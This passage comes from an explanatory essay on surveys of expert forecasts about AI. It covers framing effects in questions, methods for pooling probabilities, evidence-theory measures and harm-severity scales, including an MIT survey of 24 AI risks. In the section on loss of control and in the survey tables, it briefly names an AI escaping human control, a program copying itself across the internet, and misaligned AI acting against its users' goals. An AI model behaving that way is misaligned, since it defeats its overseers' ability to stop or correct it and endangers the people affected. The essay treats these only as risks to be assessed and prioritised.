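Karger also said that the mistake had little effect on the report, since each of its five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal agreed that the rest of the report survived, but pointed out that few of the 18 questions dealt with AI progress in general and that this one appeared twice in the announcement. Both points seem right. The error affects the figure many readers would have most wanted to quote, but it does not undermine LEAP's forecasts of electricity use or driverless taxis.

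Within about three weeks, the institute corrected its report to say that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists" will say progress most closely matches the rapid scenario. For future surveys, titotal suggests asking for the probability of each scenario directly, then adding a question about the panel that can be scored later. Asking both questions would take panelists a few more minutes and would show what they believe and how well they predict their colleagues' answers.

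A related survey of economists and AI experts, which opened in October 2025, used the second of titotal's three questions. Respondents were told to consider both their uncertainty about AI and the disagreement they expected among experts. This was clearer than asking for a vote share, but the answers still mix beliefs about AI with beliefs about the panel.

### How the list of options shapes the answer

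Bouchard originally complained about the scenarios. Even the lowest option, "slow progress", has AI doing many freelance software jobs and robots loading dishwashers in some homes. Bouchard called this nearly AGI, and in a comment on titotal's article put the chance of such capabilities by the end of 2030 at well under one in a thousand. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus tend to expect fast progress, but even they did not expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032. If the slowest option is ambitious, respondents may take it as a hint about what the organisers consider normal and raise their forecasts.

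Under Bouchard's post, Connacher Murphy of the institute replied that "best matching" also covers worlds with less progress than the slow scenario, and that some people thought AI had already reached that scenario in 2025. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, argued that the answers showed no sign of a problem, because panelists expected only 28% of the panel to choose "slow" and so can't have thought the description wildly optimistic.

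Bouchard's reply to this was strong. If 95% had chosen "slow", someone could just as easily have argued that respondents had seen through the wording. An argument that works for every result can't show that the wording was harmless. Showing that would require giving a random half of the panel a second version of the question.

Events since then have supported the institute's view of the slow scenario more than Bouchard's, at least on software, where AI has probably reached that standard four years early. The design still has a drawback, because someone who expected AI to stall completely in 2025 had to pick the same option as someone who expected exactly the slow scenario, and readers can't distinguish the two views from the results.

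Both the number of options and their content affect the estimates. When people spread probability over a list, they tend to start from an equal split and adjust too little, which psychologists call partition dependence. Splitting one category into two therefore tends to raise the total probability people give it.

This effect could affect answers on the impact scale, because LEAP offered only six of Silver's ten levels. Suppose a panelist believes there is a 60% chance of level 8 or above but gives an answer halfway between that belief and an equal split across the levels offered. The table shows how the reported figure would change with the list of levels.

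| Options offered | Equal-split share for level 8 or above | Reported chance of level 8 or above |
|---|---|---|
| All ten levels | 30% | 45% |
| Levels 5 to 10, as in LEAP | 50% | 55% |
| Levels 5 to 7 merged into one option, plus 8, 9 and 10 | 75% | 67.5% |

The panelist's belief is the same in every row. The list of levels may influence real panelists less than this, especially those who have thought about the subject, and LEAP had a good reason to leave out levels that describe ideas in the shower. But when the results of two surveys with different lists differ by ten percentage points, the lists alone could explain the difference.

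Wording can have an even larger effect. In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers about when machines would be able to do all human work. The researchers gave a 50% chance by 2047 when asked about all *tasks*, but by 2116 when asked about all *occupations*. This gap is odd because an occupation is largely a collection of tasks. The group had also found gaps of more than 60 years in its earlier surveys.

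The two versions also differed in other ways that may explain some of the difference in the answers. Only the version about tasks told researchers to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The version about occupations first had them consider several specific jobs, which may have reminded them how much work is hard to automate. Whatever the cause, a newspaper that reported only one of the two dates would badly mislead its readers about what AI researchers expect.

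### From 5% to one in 15 million

In the most extreme case, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100 in two ways, according to Bouchard. The median was 5%, or one in 20, when they answered with a percentage. It was one in 15 million, 750,000 times lower, when they answered in the form "one in X" and saw the odds of some rare events, such as being struck by lightning.

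Bouchard dates the experiment to existential risk research the institute published in 2023. The experiment appears to come from the institute's report on the 2022 persuasion tournament, which also covered a survey of the public.

The two versions differed in both the form of the answer and the examples, so the medians alone can't show which change mattered more. Either could plausibly have a large effect. People who answer in percentages rarely use decimals, and 1% or 5% may be the smallest number that comes to mind for something unlikely but alarming. A list of rare accidents lowers estimates by making one in a million seem like an ordinary answer.

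The lower figure isn't necessarily more accurate. The odds of a lightning strike are a poor guide to the odds of extinction, and a chance of one in 15 million over most of a century would mean that nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI together pose almost no risk of it. The size of the gap suggests that many respondents had no settled belief and based their answer on the scale they were shown.

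Murphy objected to using this experiment against LEAP's scenario question, because measuring very small probabilities is a special problem and the scenarios involve much larger ones. The distinction is fair, and Murphy said the institute was testing the effects of framing within LEAP. But it applies less to questions about catastrophe, where LEAP's experts gave a median of 0.3% for 2030. Experts who have studied the subject for years may well give steadier estimates than the public. Even if someone scored them in 2030, though, the Brier score would give them almost no reason to choose carefully between one in a thousand and one in a million.

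## How many experts' estimates are combined

Readers of an expert survey usually see a single number that summarises many answers. When those answers differ by factors of hundreds or thousands, as they often do for AI catastrophe, the choice of summary can affect that number as much as the experts' opinions do.

### Three summaries of the same answers

Suppose five experts put the chance of some disaster at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The mean is 12.2%, and the median, or middle answer, is 1%. Another common summary is the geometric mean of odds. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so 10% becomes 1 to 9, or 0.111. Multiplying the five experts' odds together, taking the fifth root and converting the result back into a probability gives 1.0%.

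The median and the geometric mean agree here because each estimate is roughly ten times the one before. They separate when one expert has a change of mind:

| Change to the five estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2% | 1% | 1.0% |
| The lowest falls from 0.01% to one in a billion | 12.2% | 1% | 0.1% |
| The middle one rises from 1% to 5% | 13.0% | 5% | 1.4% |
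| The highest rises from 50% to 90% | 20.2% | 1% | 1.6% |

The most worried expert's estimate accounts for 10 of the mean's 12.2 percentage points. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends this with an example in which one expert has the right answer, the others add no information, and nobody knows which expert is right. Each of the five then has a one-in-five chance of being right, so the overall probability equals the mean.

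The geometric mean instead gives a lot of weight to very low answers. This is reasonable if the experts are careful, since a careful person who says "one in a billion" presumably has strong evidence, but a single careless answer that low can make the combined estimate far too low. The median protects against careless answers in both directions, but it also doesn't reflect how far the other experts are from the middle, even if they have good reasons.

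Two examples from the discussion below that essay show why no formula is right every time. In the first, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth person says one in 10. The mean is about 1%, which makes the tickets look like a bargain. In the second, the question is whether you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine people guess from the length of the sequence, while the tenth looks it up and finds it in every known variant of the COVID-19 virus. The ten estimates could be the same as for the lottery, but here it makes sense to trust the tenth person.

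The mean and the geometric mean also have different mathematical advantages. The geometric mean of the odds gives the same result whether experts update on new evidence before or after their estimates are combined. Suppose two experts say 1% and 10%, and new evidence triples the odds. The geometric mean is 9.1% either way, while the mean is 14.0% if the experts update first and 14.9% if their estimates are combined first.

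On the other hand, the mean keeps probabilities consistent across outcomes. In the essay's example, exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean of odds gives each event 32.5%, so the three add up to less than 100%. Rescaling them to 100% fixes this, but then the forecast for the first event depends on whether anyone asked about the other two.

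### Which summary has been more accurate

The geometric mean of odds has the best record of the three on ordinary forecasting questions. It beat the mean and the median on 69 geopolitical questions answered by about 1,300 people. On roughly 850 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, it had a Brier score of 0.116, compared with 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the mean (lower is better). Those scores gave recent forecasts more weight. With equal weights, they worsened to 0.130, 0.134 and 0.138, so the weighting mattered more than the choice of formula.

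The three summaries can't differ much when the experts roughly agree. Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, published six members' estimates of the chance of a major natural pandemic within ten years, ranging from 10% to 30%. The group combined them with a geometric mean of the probabilities themselves, which gave 22%. The mean is 23% and the median is 24.5%.

This record is weak evidence about how to combine estimates of AI catastrophe. Few questions about such unlikely events have known outcomes, and the Brier score hardly distinguishes one tiny probability from another. Yet the choice of summary matters most for these estimates, because they can range from one in ten thousand to one in two.

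The choice between the mean and the median also depends on what the number is for. If the disaster in the first example would cost $1 billion and all five experts are equally likely to be right, the expected loss is 12.2% of that, or $122 million. The median would give only $10 million. Someone buying insurance should probably use the mean, while someone who wants to know what a typical expert thinks should use the median. Publishing both is helpful, because a mean of 12% next to a median of 1% shows that a few experts are very worried.

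### Medians that don't add up

LEAP reports medians for most questions but means for its scales. The reason is easiest to see with three imaginary experts who spread their probability over three levels:

| | Level 7 | Level 8 | Level 9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 70% | 20% | 10% | 100% |
| Second expert | 10% | 70% | 20% | 100% |
| Third expert | 20% | 10% | 70% | 100% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
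| Mean | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 100% |

Each expert strongly favours one level, but the medians leave out these strong opinions because only one expert holds each of them. Real answers are less extreme. When LEAP asked experts about its slow, moderate and rapid scenarios again in February 2026, their medians were 23.7%, 50.2% and 20%, which add up to 93.9%.

Multiplying medians can cause much larger errors. Suppose three experts estimate the chance that AI becomes extremely powerful, and then the chance of disaster if it does:

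| | Extremely powerful AI | Disaster if so | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Second expert | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Third expert | 2% | 90% | 1.8% |

The medians of the first two columns are both 50%, so multiplying them gives 25%, but the median of the experts' own overall estimates is only 1.8%. Multiplying the means gives 22%, while the mean overall estimate is 9%. Both products are too high because the experts who think powerful AI is likely are the ones who think it is safe.

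The solution is to do the calculation for each person first, then summarise the results. The Forecasting Research Institute did this when it estimated how much of the century's catastrophic risk comes from AI. It divided each respondent's probability of an AI-related catastrophe by the same person's probability of a catastrophe from any cause, then took the median of those ratios. If AI progress is rapid, the median ratio is 67%. Dividing the two medians, 10% and 15%, also gives 67%, but the two methods can give different answers.

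### Separating uncertainty from disagreement

For a quantity such as the share of work hours that AI will assist, Murphy and colleagues fit a probability distribution to the three percentiles each expert gave, then average the distributions. Drawing a value at random from the pooled distribution is equivalent to picking an expert at random and then drawing a value at random from that expert's distribution.

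A pooled distribution can be wide because each expert is unsure or because the experts disagree. The law of total variance separates these causes:

Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *I*)] + Var(E[*Y* | *I*])

Here *Y* is the quantity and *I* is the randomly chosen expert. Variance measures spread and is the average squared distance from the mean. The first term on the right is the average of the experts' own variances, and the second is the variance of their central forecasts.

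For example, suppose one expert's forecast has a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 5 points, while another's has a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 15 points. Their variances are 25 and 225, which average 125. Each mean is 10 points from the overall mean of 20%, so disagreement adds 100. The total variance is 225, of which 56% comes from the experts' own uncertainty and 44% from disagreement between them.

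Across all the LEAP questions that allowed this calculation, each expert's own uncertainty made up 49% of the variance and disagreement between experts made up 51%. A chart showing only the experts' central forecasts would therefore leave out about half of the variation. Among members of the public, uncertainty made up 37%. Either they disagree more than experts do, or they are individually more confident than they should be.

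When experts forecast the share of work hours that generative AI assists, they are less sure about more distant years, but their disagreement grows even faster. The pooled distribution's standard deviation grows from 5.7 points for 2025 to 22 points for 2030, while the part due to experts' own uncertainty falls from 65% to 53%. The middle half of the pooled distribution for 2030 runs from 7.3% to 34.6%, so the forecast is much less precise than the median expert's 18% suggests.

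These shares depend partly on the curve the researchers fit, because three percentiles give little information about the extremes. The shares also can't reveal mistakes that all the experts share. If every expert relied on the same wrong assumption, both terms could be small even though the forecast was far off.

### Why good forecasts can make a poor pool

It might seem that averaging the forecasts of two well-calibrated people would produce another well-calibrated forecast, but often it doesn't.

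The average of two well-calibrated forecasts can be too close to 50%, because two separate pieces of evidence are stronger than one. In a simple example, an event happens half the time, and two forecasters each see a different clue that is right 80% of the time, independently of the other. Each forecaster always says 80% or 20% and is perfectly calibrated. When both say 80%, their average is also 80%. But both clues are right 64% of the time and both are wrong only 4% of the time, so in those cases the event happens 64 times out of 68, or 94% of the time.

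The geometric mean of the odds is also 80% here. Forecasters sometimes correct for this by extremizing, which means raising the combined odds to a power greater than one. The right power in this example is two, which turns odds of 4 to 1 into 16 to 1. If both forecasters had seen the same clue, 80% would have been correct and extremizing would have made the forecast worse. Extremizing improved accuracy on the geopolitical questions but not consistently on Metaculus.

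Pooled distributions have a similar weakness. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, disagreement between forecasts widens the pooled distribution and may leave it underconfident even when every individual forecast is well calibrated. But if the individual forecasts are overconfident, the extra width can improve calibration.

One alternative is to average the experts' percentiles instead of their probabilities, which gives a narrower result according to *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026). If the two work-hours forecasts above were bell curves, this would produce a standard deviation of 10 points instead of 15. Another is the beta-transformed pool in *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011), which passes the pooled probabilities through an adjustable curve to make them more or less confident. But the curve's settings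 have to come from past data, according to *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025). People forecasting AI in 2040 have no outcomes to learn from, unlike weather forecasters, who have plenty.

Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that their pool may not be the most accurate way to combine forecasts. It is better evidence of the range of expert opinion than of the range of likely outcomes.

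### Who is counted

Any summary also depends on who answered. Among the people LEAP invited, 3.5% of those from industry took part, compared with 11% of policy researchers. People on the original lists recommended another 172 candidates, who may have tended to share the views of those who recommended them.

Murphy and colleagues correct for some of this imbalance with a standard polling method called raking. It adjusts the weight of each person's answers until the panel matches the invited population on one trait, does the same for each other trait in turn, and repeats the cycle until the panel roughly matches on all of them. People with ties to effective altruism were twice as common among respondents as among those invited. Correcting for that trait alone would mean counting each of their answers about 0.42 times as much as anyone else's. Employees of top AI companies were underrepresented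 and needed more weight. The weighting makes the panel more representative, but it also gives a couple of dozen people a large influence.

Dropout is a separate problem for a panel that tracks opinion over time. The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, but by only 4% between the second and third. If half of 100 experts expect AI to reach level 7 and half expect level 9, the mean is 8. If 20 of those who expect level 7 then leave, the mean rises to 8.25 although nobody has changed their mind. This increase of 0.25 is larger than the 0.20 increase LEAP reported for experts between 2025 and 2026.

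The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this problem by comparing only the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times. The comparison shows how their views changed, but the people who dropped out may have changed their minds differently. Researchers can adjust for dropout that depends on earlier answers, but not easily for dropout caused by opinions people formed after their last survey.

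The mix of professions seems to matter little. Murphy and colleagues made 408 pairwise comparisons among groups of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, and 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20, so there is little sign that economists are generally sceptical about AI or industry staff generally enthusiastic. But the groups are small, so the comparisons could easily have missed real differences.

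The groups may also agree about AI but disagree about its consequences. In February 2026, LEAP asked how fast the economy would be growing in 2030 if AI progress were rapid. The median computer scientist said 5% a year and the median economist said 3%. For a question like that, the choice to give each profession a quarter of the weight affects the combined estimate. Another option is to give more weight to people with better track records, once enough of their forecasts can be checked.

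### Keeping ignorance apart from chance

All these methods assume that each expert's view can be expressed as a probability. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) argues that a probability often hides how little an expert knows ("P(doom)" is a popular name for the probability that AI causes an apocalypse). Lohn, who works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, proposes two additional measures from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen. Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence that it won't.

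Lohn illustrates Belief and Plausibility with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, and you know nothing about the other three. The Belief that the next roll will be a star is 1/6, since you know of only one star. The Plausibility is 4/6, since all three unseen sides could also have stars. If you had to give a probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 reflects ignorance, and looking at the other sides would close it, though the roll would still be a matter of chance.

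An expert's view of AI can take the same form, with three numbers that add up to 100%: evidence for catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance. To get a probability, Lohn divides the evidence for catastrophe by the total evidence on both sides. Lohn applies this to two groups in an earlier study, sceptics who put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.1% and a concerned group who put it at 25%. These are numbers they *could* have had in mind:

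| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% | 0.05% | 50.05% |
| Concerned group | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% | 0.05% | 99.85% |

The two groups' probabilities differ by a factor of 250, but their Belief is the same. In this version, they agree about the evidence for extinction and disagree about how much evidence there is against it. If that were true, they could focus their debate on the evidence against it. Lohn does not claim that the groups thought this, and their written arguments suggest that they also disagreed about the evidence for extinction.

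The example depends heavily on how Lohn converts evidence into probability. Splitting the ignorance evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe would instead give about 25% for the sceptics and 50% for the concerned group. The ratio between the two estimates would fall from 250 to 2, with no change in the evidence.

Combining experts raises the same difficulty. Suppose one is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain, and their evidence is independent. The result depends on what they mean by the remaining 85% and 80%:

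| Meaning of the remainder | Rule for combining | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | Either rule | 32% | 100% |
| "It won't happen" | Yager's rule | 3% | 32% |
| "It won't happen" | Dempster's rule | 4.2% | 4.2% |

If the remainder means "I don't know", the two experts' estimates reinforce each other. If it means "it won't happen", they partly conflict, and the contradictory combinations carry 29% of the weight. Yager's rule counts that 29% as ignorance, while Dempster's rule discards it and rescales the rest.

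Most AI experts read the same papers and see the same test results, so treating their estimates as independent is usually wrong. Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling when experts share evidence. If there are only two outcomes and no ignorance, this method takes the geometric mean of the odds, which combines estimates of 15% and 20% into 17.4%.

The best argument for Belief and Plausibility is that the gap between them shows what kind of work would help. A wide gap means research is needed, while a narrow one means more research may not change the estimate much. They also require little extra effort from policymakers, who would still ask for a probability but would also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Lohn admits that the answers would still be attempts to quantify the unknowable, and that they might be less accurate than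 probabilities because analysts have less practice with them.

The main objection is that a decision still needs a single number. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and would prevent a $1 billion disaster. It is worth buying if the chance of disaster is above 1%. The concerned group's range, 0.05% to 99.85%, supports either choice. Plausibility alone is a poor guide because it is close to 100% for almost anything nobody has studied.

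A range can be enough if the precaution is very cheap. At $100,000, it would be worth buying even if the chance were only 0.05%. But at $10 million, it is worth buying only if the chance is above 1%, so anyone who buys or refuses it is acting on a judgment about whether the chance is that high, even if they won't state a probability.

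## Scales of harm severity and the survey of 272 experts

In *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale, similar to Torino scale*, Turchin and Denkenberger proposed grading risks by six colours, from white to purple. They modelled the scale on the Torino scale, which astronomers use to show how much concern an approaching asteroid deserves. Each colour stands for a range of probabilities over the next 100 years if scientists know the risk's probability. For risks whose probability they don't know, such as AI, the colour stands for the level of preventive action the risk calls for.

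Turchin and Denkenberger rated AI red, just below purple. They rated synthetic biology, nanotechnology, full-scale nuclear war and a large global food shortfall orange, natural pandemics, supervolcanoes and global warming yellow, and asteroids green. They argue that the right amount of prevention often depends little on the exact probability. This is plausible for large risks, since a government would presumably want a major effort against extinction whether the chance were 5% or 20%. It is less plausible for small ones. A big enough asteroid could end humanity, and the main reason to rate asteroids green is that such impacts are rare. So whoever assigns the colours still needs a rough idea of the probability, even if the public never sees it.

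They also ranked risks by how much they could destroy. A hostile AI could end all life on Earth, but they ranked false vacuum decay as worse than any other risk. This is a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy the universe. They ranked AI lower because a more powerful civilisation elsewhere might contain it.

In Science 2.0, the physicist Tommaso Dorigo sketched a Torino scale for AI alone, which scores each threat from 0 to 10 by its severity and likelihood.

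| Severity | Score |
|---|---|
| Low: harm limited to one region or field | 0 to 4 |
| Medium: major disruption to society or the environment | 4 to 8, rising with likelihood |
| High: a threat to humanity's existence | 9 if the chance is below one in 10,000, otherwise 10 |

Dorigo wanted to draw attention to the threats with the largest product of likelihood and severity, but at the top of the scale likelihood barely affects the score. A one-in-5,000 chance of extinction and an even chance both score 10. A one-in-a-billion chance of extinction scores 9, higher than a near-certain upheaval of society. This ranking may be right for someone who thinks extinction is incomparably bad, but a threat that already scores 10 can become thousands of times more likely without its score changing. The original Torino scale is useful because an asteroid's rating changes as astronomers track its orbit.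 Dorigo called the likelihoods "totally arbitrary" and said the scores should not guide spending, but hoped that people who disagreed with the numbers would start a discussion.

Loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, also comes in degrees. One approach grades it by severity, meaning how many people it harms and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt. A trading program that ruins thousands of customers before someone switches it off causes severe but brief harm. A program that copies itself across the internet and slows a few computers causes mild harm but may be very hard to stop. The worst failures harm a great many people badly and can't be stopped. Measuring persistence is useful because a failure that nobody can interrupt deserves attention even while it does little damage.

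### A survey of 24 risks

Unlike these scales, the five-level scale of harm in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) came with probabilities from a large group of experts. The team, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries about 24 risks, ranging from discrimination and scams to AI that pursues its own goals. Apart from one question about their greatest concerns, the experts rated only risks they knew about, so 163 were eligible to rate the lack of transparency in AI systems but only 34 to rate environmental harm.

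For each risk, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm that it might cause in the next five years. These are three of the scale's ten kinds of harm:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| 2, Minor | Moderate to severe injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
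| 3, Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4, Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5, Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | Global collapse of democracy, or authoritarian rule that cannot be undone |

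The other seven kinds of harm cover infrastructure, property, the environment, toxic content, discrimination, human rights and privacy. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts were to use the highest level that applied, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the survey. A risk that killed nobody but cost $100 billion would therefore count as catastrophic.

The experts answered for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

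The survey used the Delphi method, with rounds in September, October and November 2025. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. One expert raised some estimates after other panelists suggested in comments that competition between developers could underlie quite severe harms. Another, who had rated the harm from relying too much on AI, wrote, "I stand by my prior estimates."

Saeri and colleagues report no overall figure for how far the estimates moved between rounds, so it is unclear how much the exchange of views influenced them. The survey also pre-filled people's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave an answer unchanged. After three rounds, the experts still disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe.

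### What the experts expected

Under business as usual, the average chance of catastrophic harm within five years was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. These five had the highest average severity on the scale from 1 to 5:

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophic harm | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
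| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

The intervals come from bootstrapping, which redraws the panel at random many times and recalculates the average each time. They show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how uncertain the future is. Saeri and colleagues say the percentages summarise expert belief rather than real-world frequencies. They also warn that small changes in the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line.

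The order of the five means little, since the first and last differ by 0.05 of a level. Ranking by average severity also favours risks that are likely to do moderate harm. The experts gave misaligned AI, which acts against the goals of its users or designers, about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe. That is higher than the figure for false information, yet misaligned AI is not among the five.

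The priorities changed again when all the experts, including those who had not rated a given risk, chose the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, on 27% of the lists, followed by concentration of power on 24%. Dangerous capabilities appeared on 22%. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth here but 20th by severity, perhaps because people worry about things the severity scale doesn't capture well.

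The scale has no category for harm to AI systems, although one of the 24 risks was the mistreatment of AI that might be sentient. Some experts said they did not know how to rate this risk. Saeri and colleagues left it out of their main charts and asked readers not to take its low ratings as a sign that it is unimportant. They still include it when they report that "all 24 risks" have at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with mitigation.

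### What mitigation changed

Experts expected pragmatic measures to reduce the severity of every risk by 0.36 to 0.53 of a level. Their estimated chance of catastrophe fell most for some of the risks where it had been highest.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
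| Misaligned AI | 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 17% | 7% |

Two other risks stayed above 10%, environmental harm at 12% and inequality and unemployment at 11%.

A high estimate has more room to fall, so the risks with the biggest falls aren't necessarily the easiest to reduce. Comparing percentage falls partly corrects for this. The estimate for competition fell by more than half, and the estimate for concentration of power by about two-fifths. Two experts' comments may explain the difference. One thought developers could ease the competition fairly easily by forming a jointly owned insurance company and policing one another through it. Another argued that power would stay concentrated because the companies that build AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits.

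The estimates for the mitigation scenario are harder to interpret than the others. "Pragmatic" could mean voluntary testing to one expert and binding regulation to another, and Saeri and colleagues kept the description short because they feared that details would influence the answers. People who give an estimate for the world without new measures may also feel obliged to give a lower one for the world with them. One expert noticed a shift of about five percentage points for overreliance and wondered how much of it came from a preference for round numbers.

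The experts assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, but judged users and the wider public to be the most vulnerable. A developer that slows down to make its models safer bears the losses from the delay, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Saeri and colleagues conclude that voluntary action will not be enough.

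They also argue that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), Neil Thompson, one of the study's lead researchers, compares AI with nuclear power and aviation, where nobody would accept risks that large. The comparison is compelling if the catastrophe is a million deaths, but much less so if it is $100 billion in losses spread over five years.

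### Why the 18 risks can't be added together

If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of avoiding all 18 catastrophes would be 0.9 to the 18th power, or about 15%, and the chance of at least one would be about 85%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this overall probability and warn against inferring a high one, because catastrophes are likely to be correlated.

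Correlation between the risks could matter a lot. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI becomes very powerful and poorly controlled. If it does, each of the 18 risks has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe; otherwise, none does. Each risk still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is only 20%.

Some of the risks also overlap by definition. If AI helped someone make a biological weapon, the result could count under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". Other risks are causes of harm more than kinds of harm. One expert gave "governance failure" a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads to races between developers and unsafe products. Another gave "lack of transparency" a low chance of harm because other items on the list already covered its consequences. The first expert's method counts the same disaster several times, which the second's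 avoids. Since the panel used both methods, even comparisons between risks are rough.

### What counts as catastrophic

Level 5, the top level, covers everything from a $100 billion loss to human extinction, and its thresholds for deaths and financial loss are not equally bad. At level 3, the upper limits are 99 casualties and $100 million, which makes one casualty equivalent to about $1 million. Level 5 begins at a million deaths or $100 billion, which makes one death equivalent to $100,000. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

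The financial threshold is probably the easiest to reach. The pilot version set it at $10 billion, and Saeri and colleagues raised it to $100 billion because some risks already do more than $10 billion of damage every year. This left no level for a loss between the two amounts, and one expert asked where such a loss belonged. The same expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year were out of work for a year, the loss would be $100 billion, which would count as catastrophic even if society as a whole was flourishing.

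Some experts divided the $100 billion threshold by five years to get $20 billion a year, and concluded that AI had already passed it. One wrote this about scams, and a comment on cyberattacks makes the same claim about those that involve AI. The idea is plausible. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, people reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. Five years at that rate would come to about $105 billion in reported losses alone, though AI is involved in only part of it. An expert who reasoned this way could put nearly all 100 points on catastrophe without expecting harm to become worse than it is now.

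Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described the top level as "an event" with more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The survey asked how likely each level of harm was over five years, and the harm did not have to come from a single event. The difference matters a lot for fraud, where millions of small thefts could add up to more than $100 billion. It also affects later checks of the forecasts. MIT runs a tracker that uses a language model to grade recorded AI incidents on ten categories of harm, but grading incidents one at a time could easily miss a catastrophe made up of small ones.

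The question also doesn't make clear whether to count all the harm that involves AI or only the harm that AI adds. In a comment on *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a forum post about the study, Vasco Grilo asked whether the estimates would change much if they covered every source of risk. If not, AI may have become associated with existing dangers without increasing them. An expert on the panel illustrated the same problem with a common estimate of kidney function, which works less well for some patients and can delay their transplants. Deaths from the delay are clearly a harm, but if the alternative is a test those patients can't afford, the estimate might not have made them worse off.

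### LEAP's question about a major harm event

LEAP's harm question, posed in May and June 2026, required a single AI-driven *event* that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median probability of such an event by 2050 was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Assuming such an event happens, experts and superforecasters both give a 25% chance that it happens by 2031 and a 50% chance that it happens by 2035.

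Multiplying these medians implies a chance of about 15.5% by 2031 and 31% by 2035 for the experts, and 17.5% and 35% for superforecasters. The experts' answers are close to what a constant yearly risk would produce. A 4% chance of a first event each year from mid-2026 would give a cumulative chance of 32% by the end of 2035 and 63% by the end of 2050. A constant risk is a little surprising, since AI will probably be far more capable in 2045 than in 2027. Either the experts expect defences to improve about as fast as the dangers grow, or they did not work out the yearly risk their answers imply.

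LEAP's 15.5% seems inconsistent with the MIT survey at first. LEAP's event should be more likely, because its threshold for deaths is 20,000 times lower and its deadline is slightly later, but the MIT experts gave a higher probability to a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone.

| | MIT and Queensland survey | LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Harm from one of 24 risks | One AI-driven event from any cause |
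| Threshold | More than 1 million deaths, $100 billion or comparable intangible harm | 50 deaths or $100 billion |
| Deadline | Late 2030 | 2031 |
| Assumption | No new measures against AI risks | None |
| Summary | Mean | Median |
| Probability | 21.5% for dangerous capabilities | About 15.5% |

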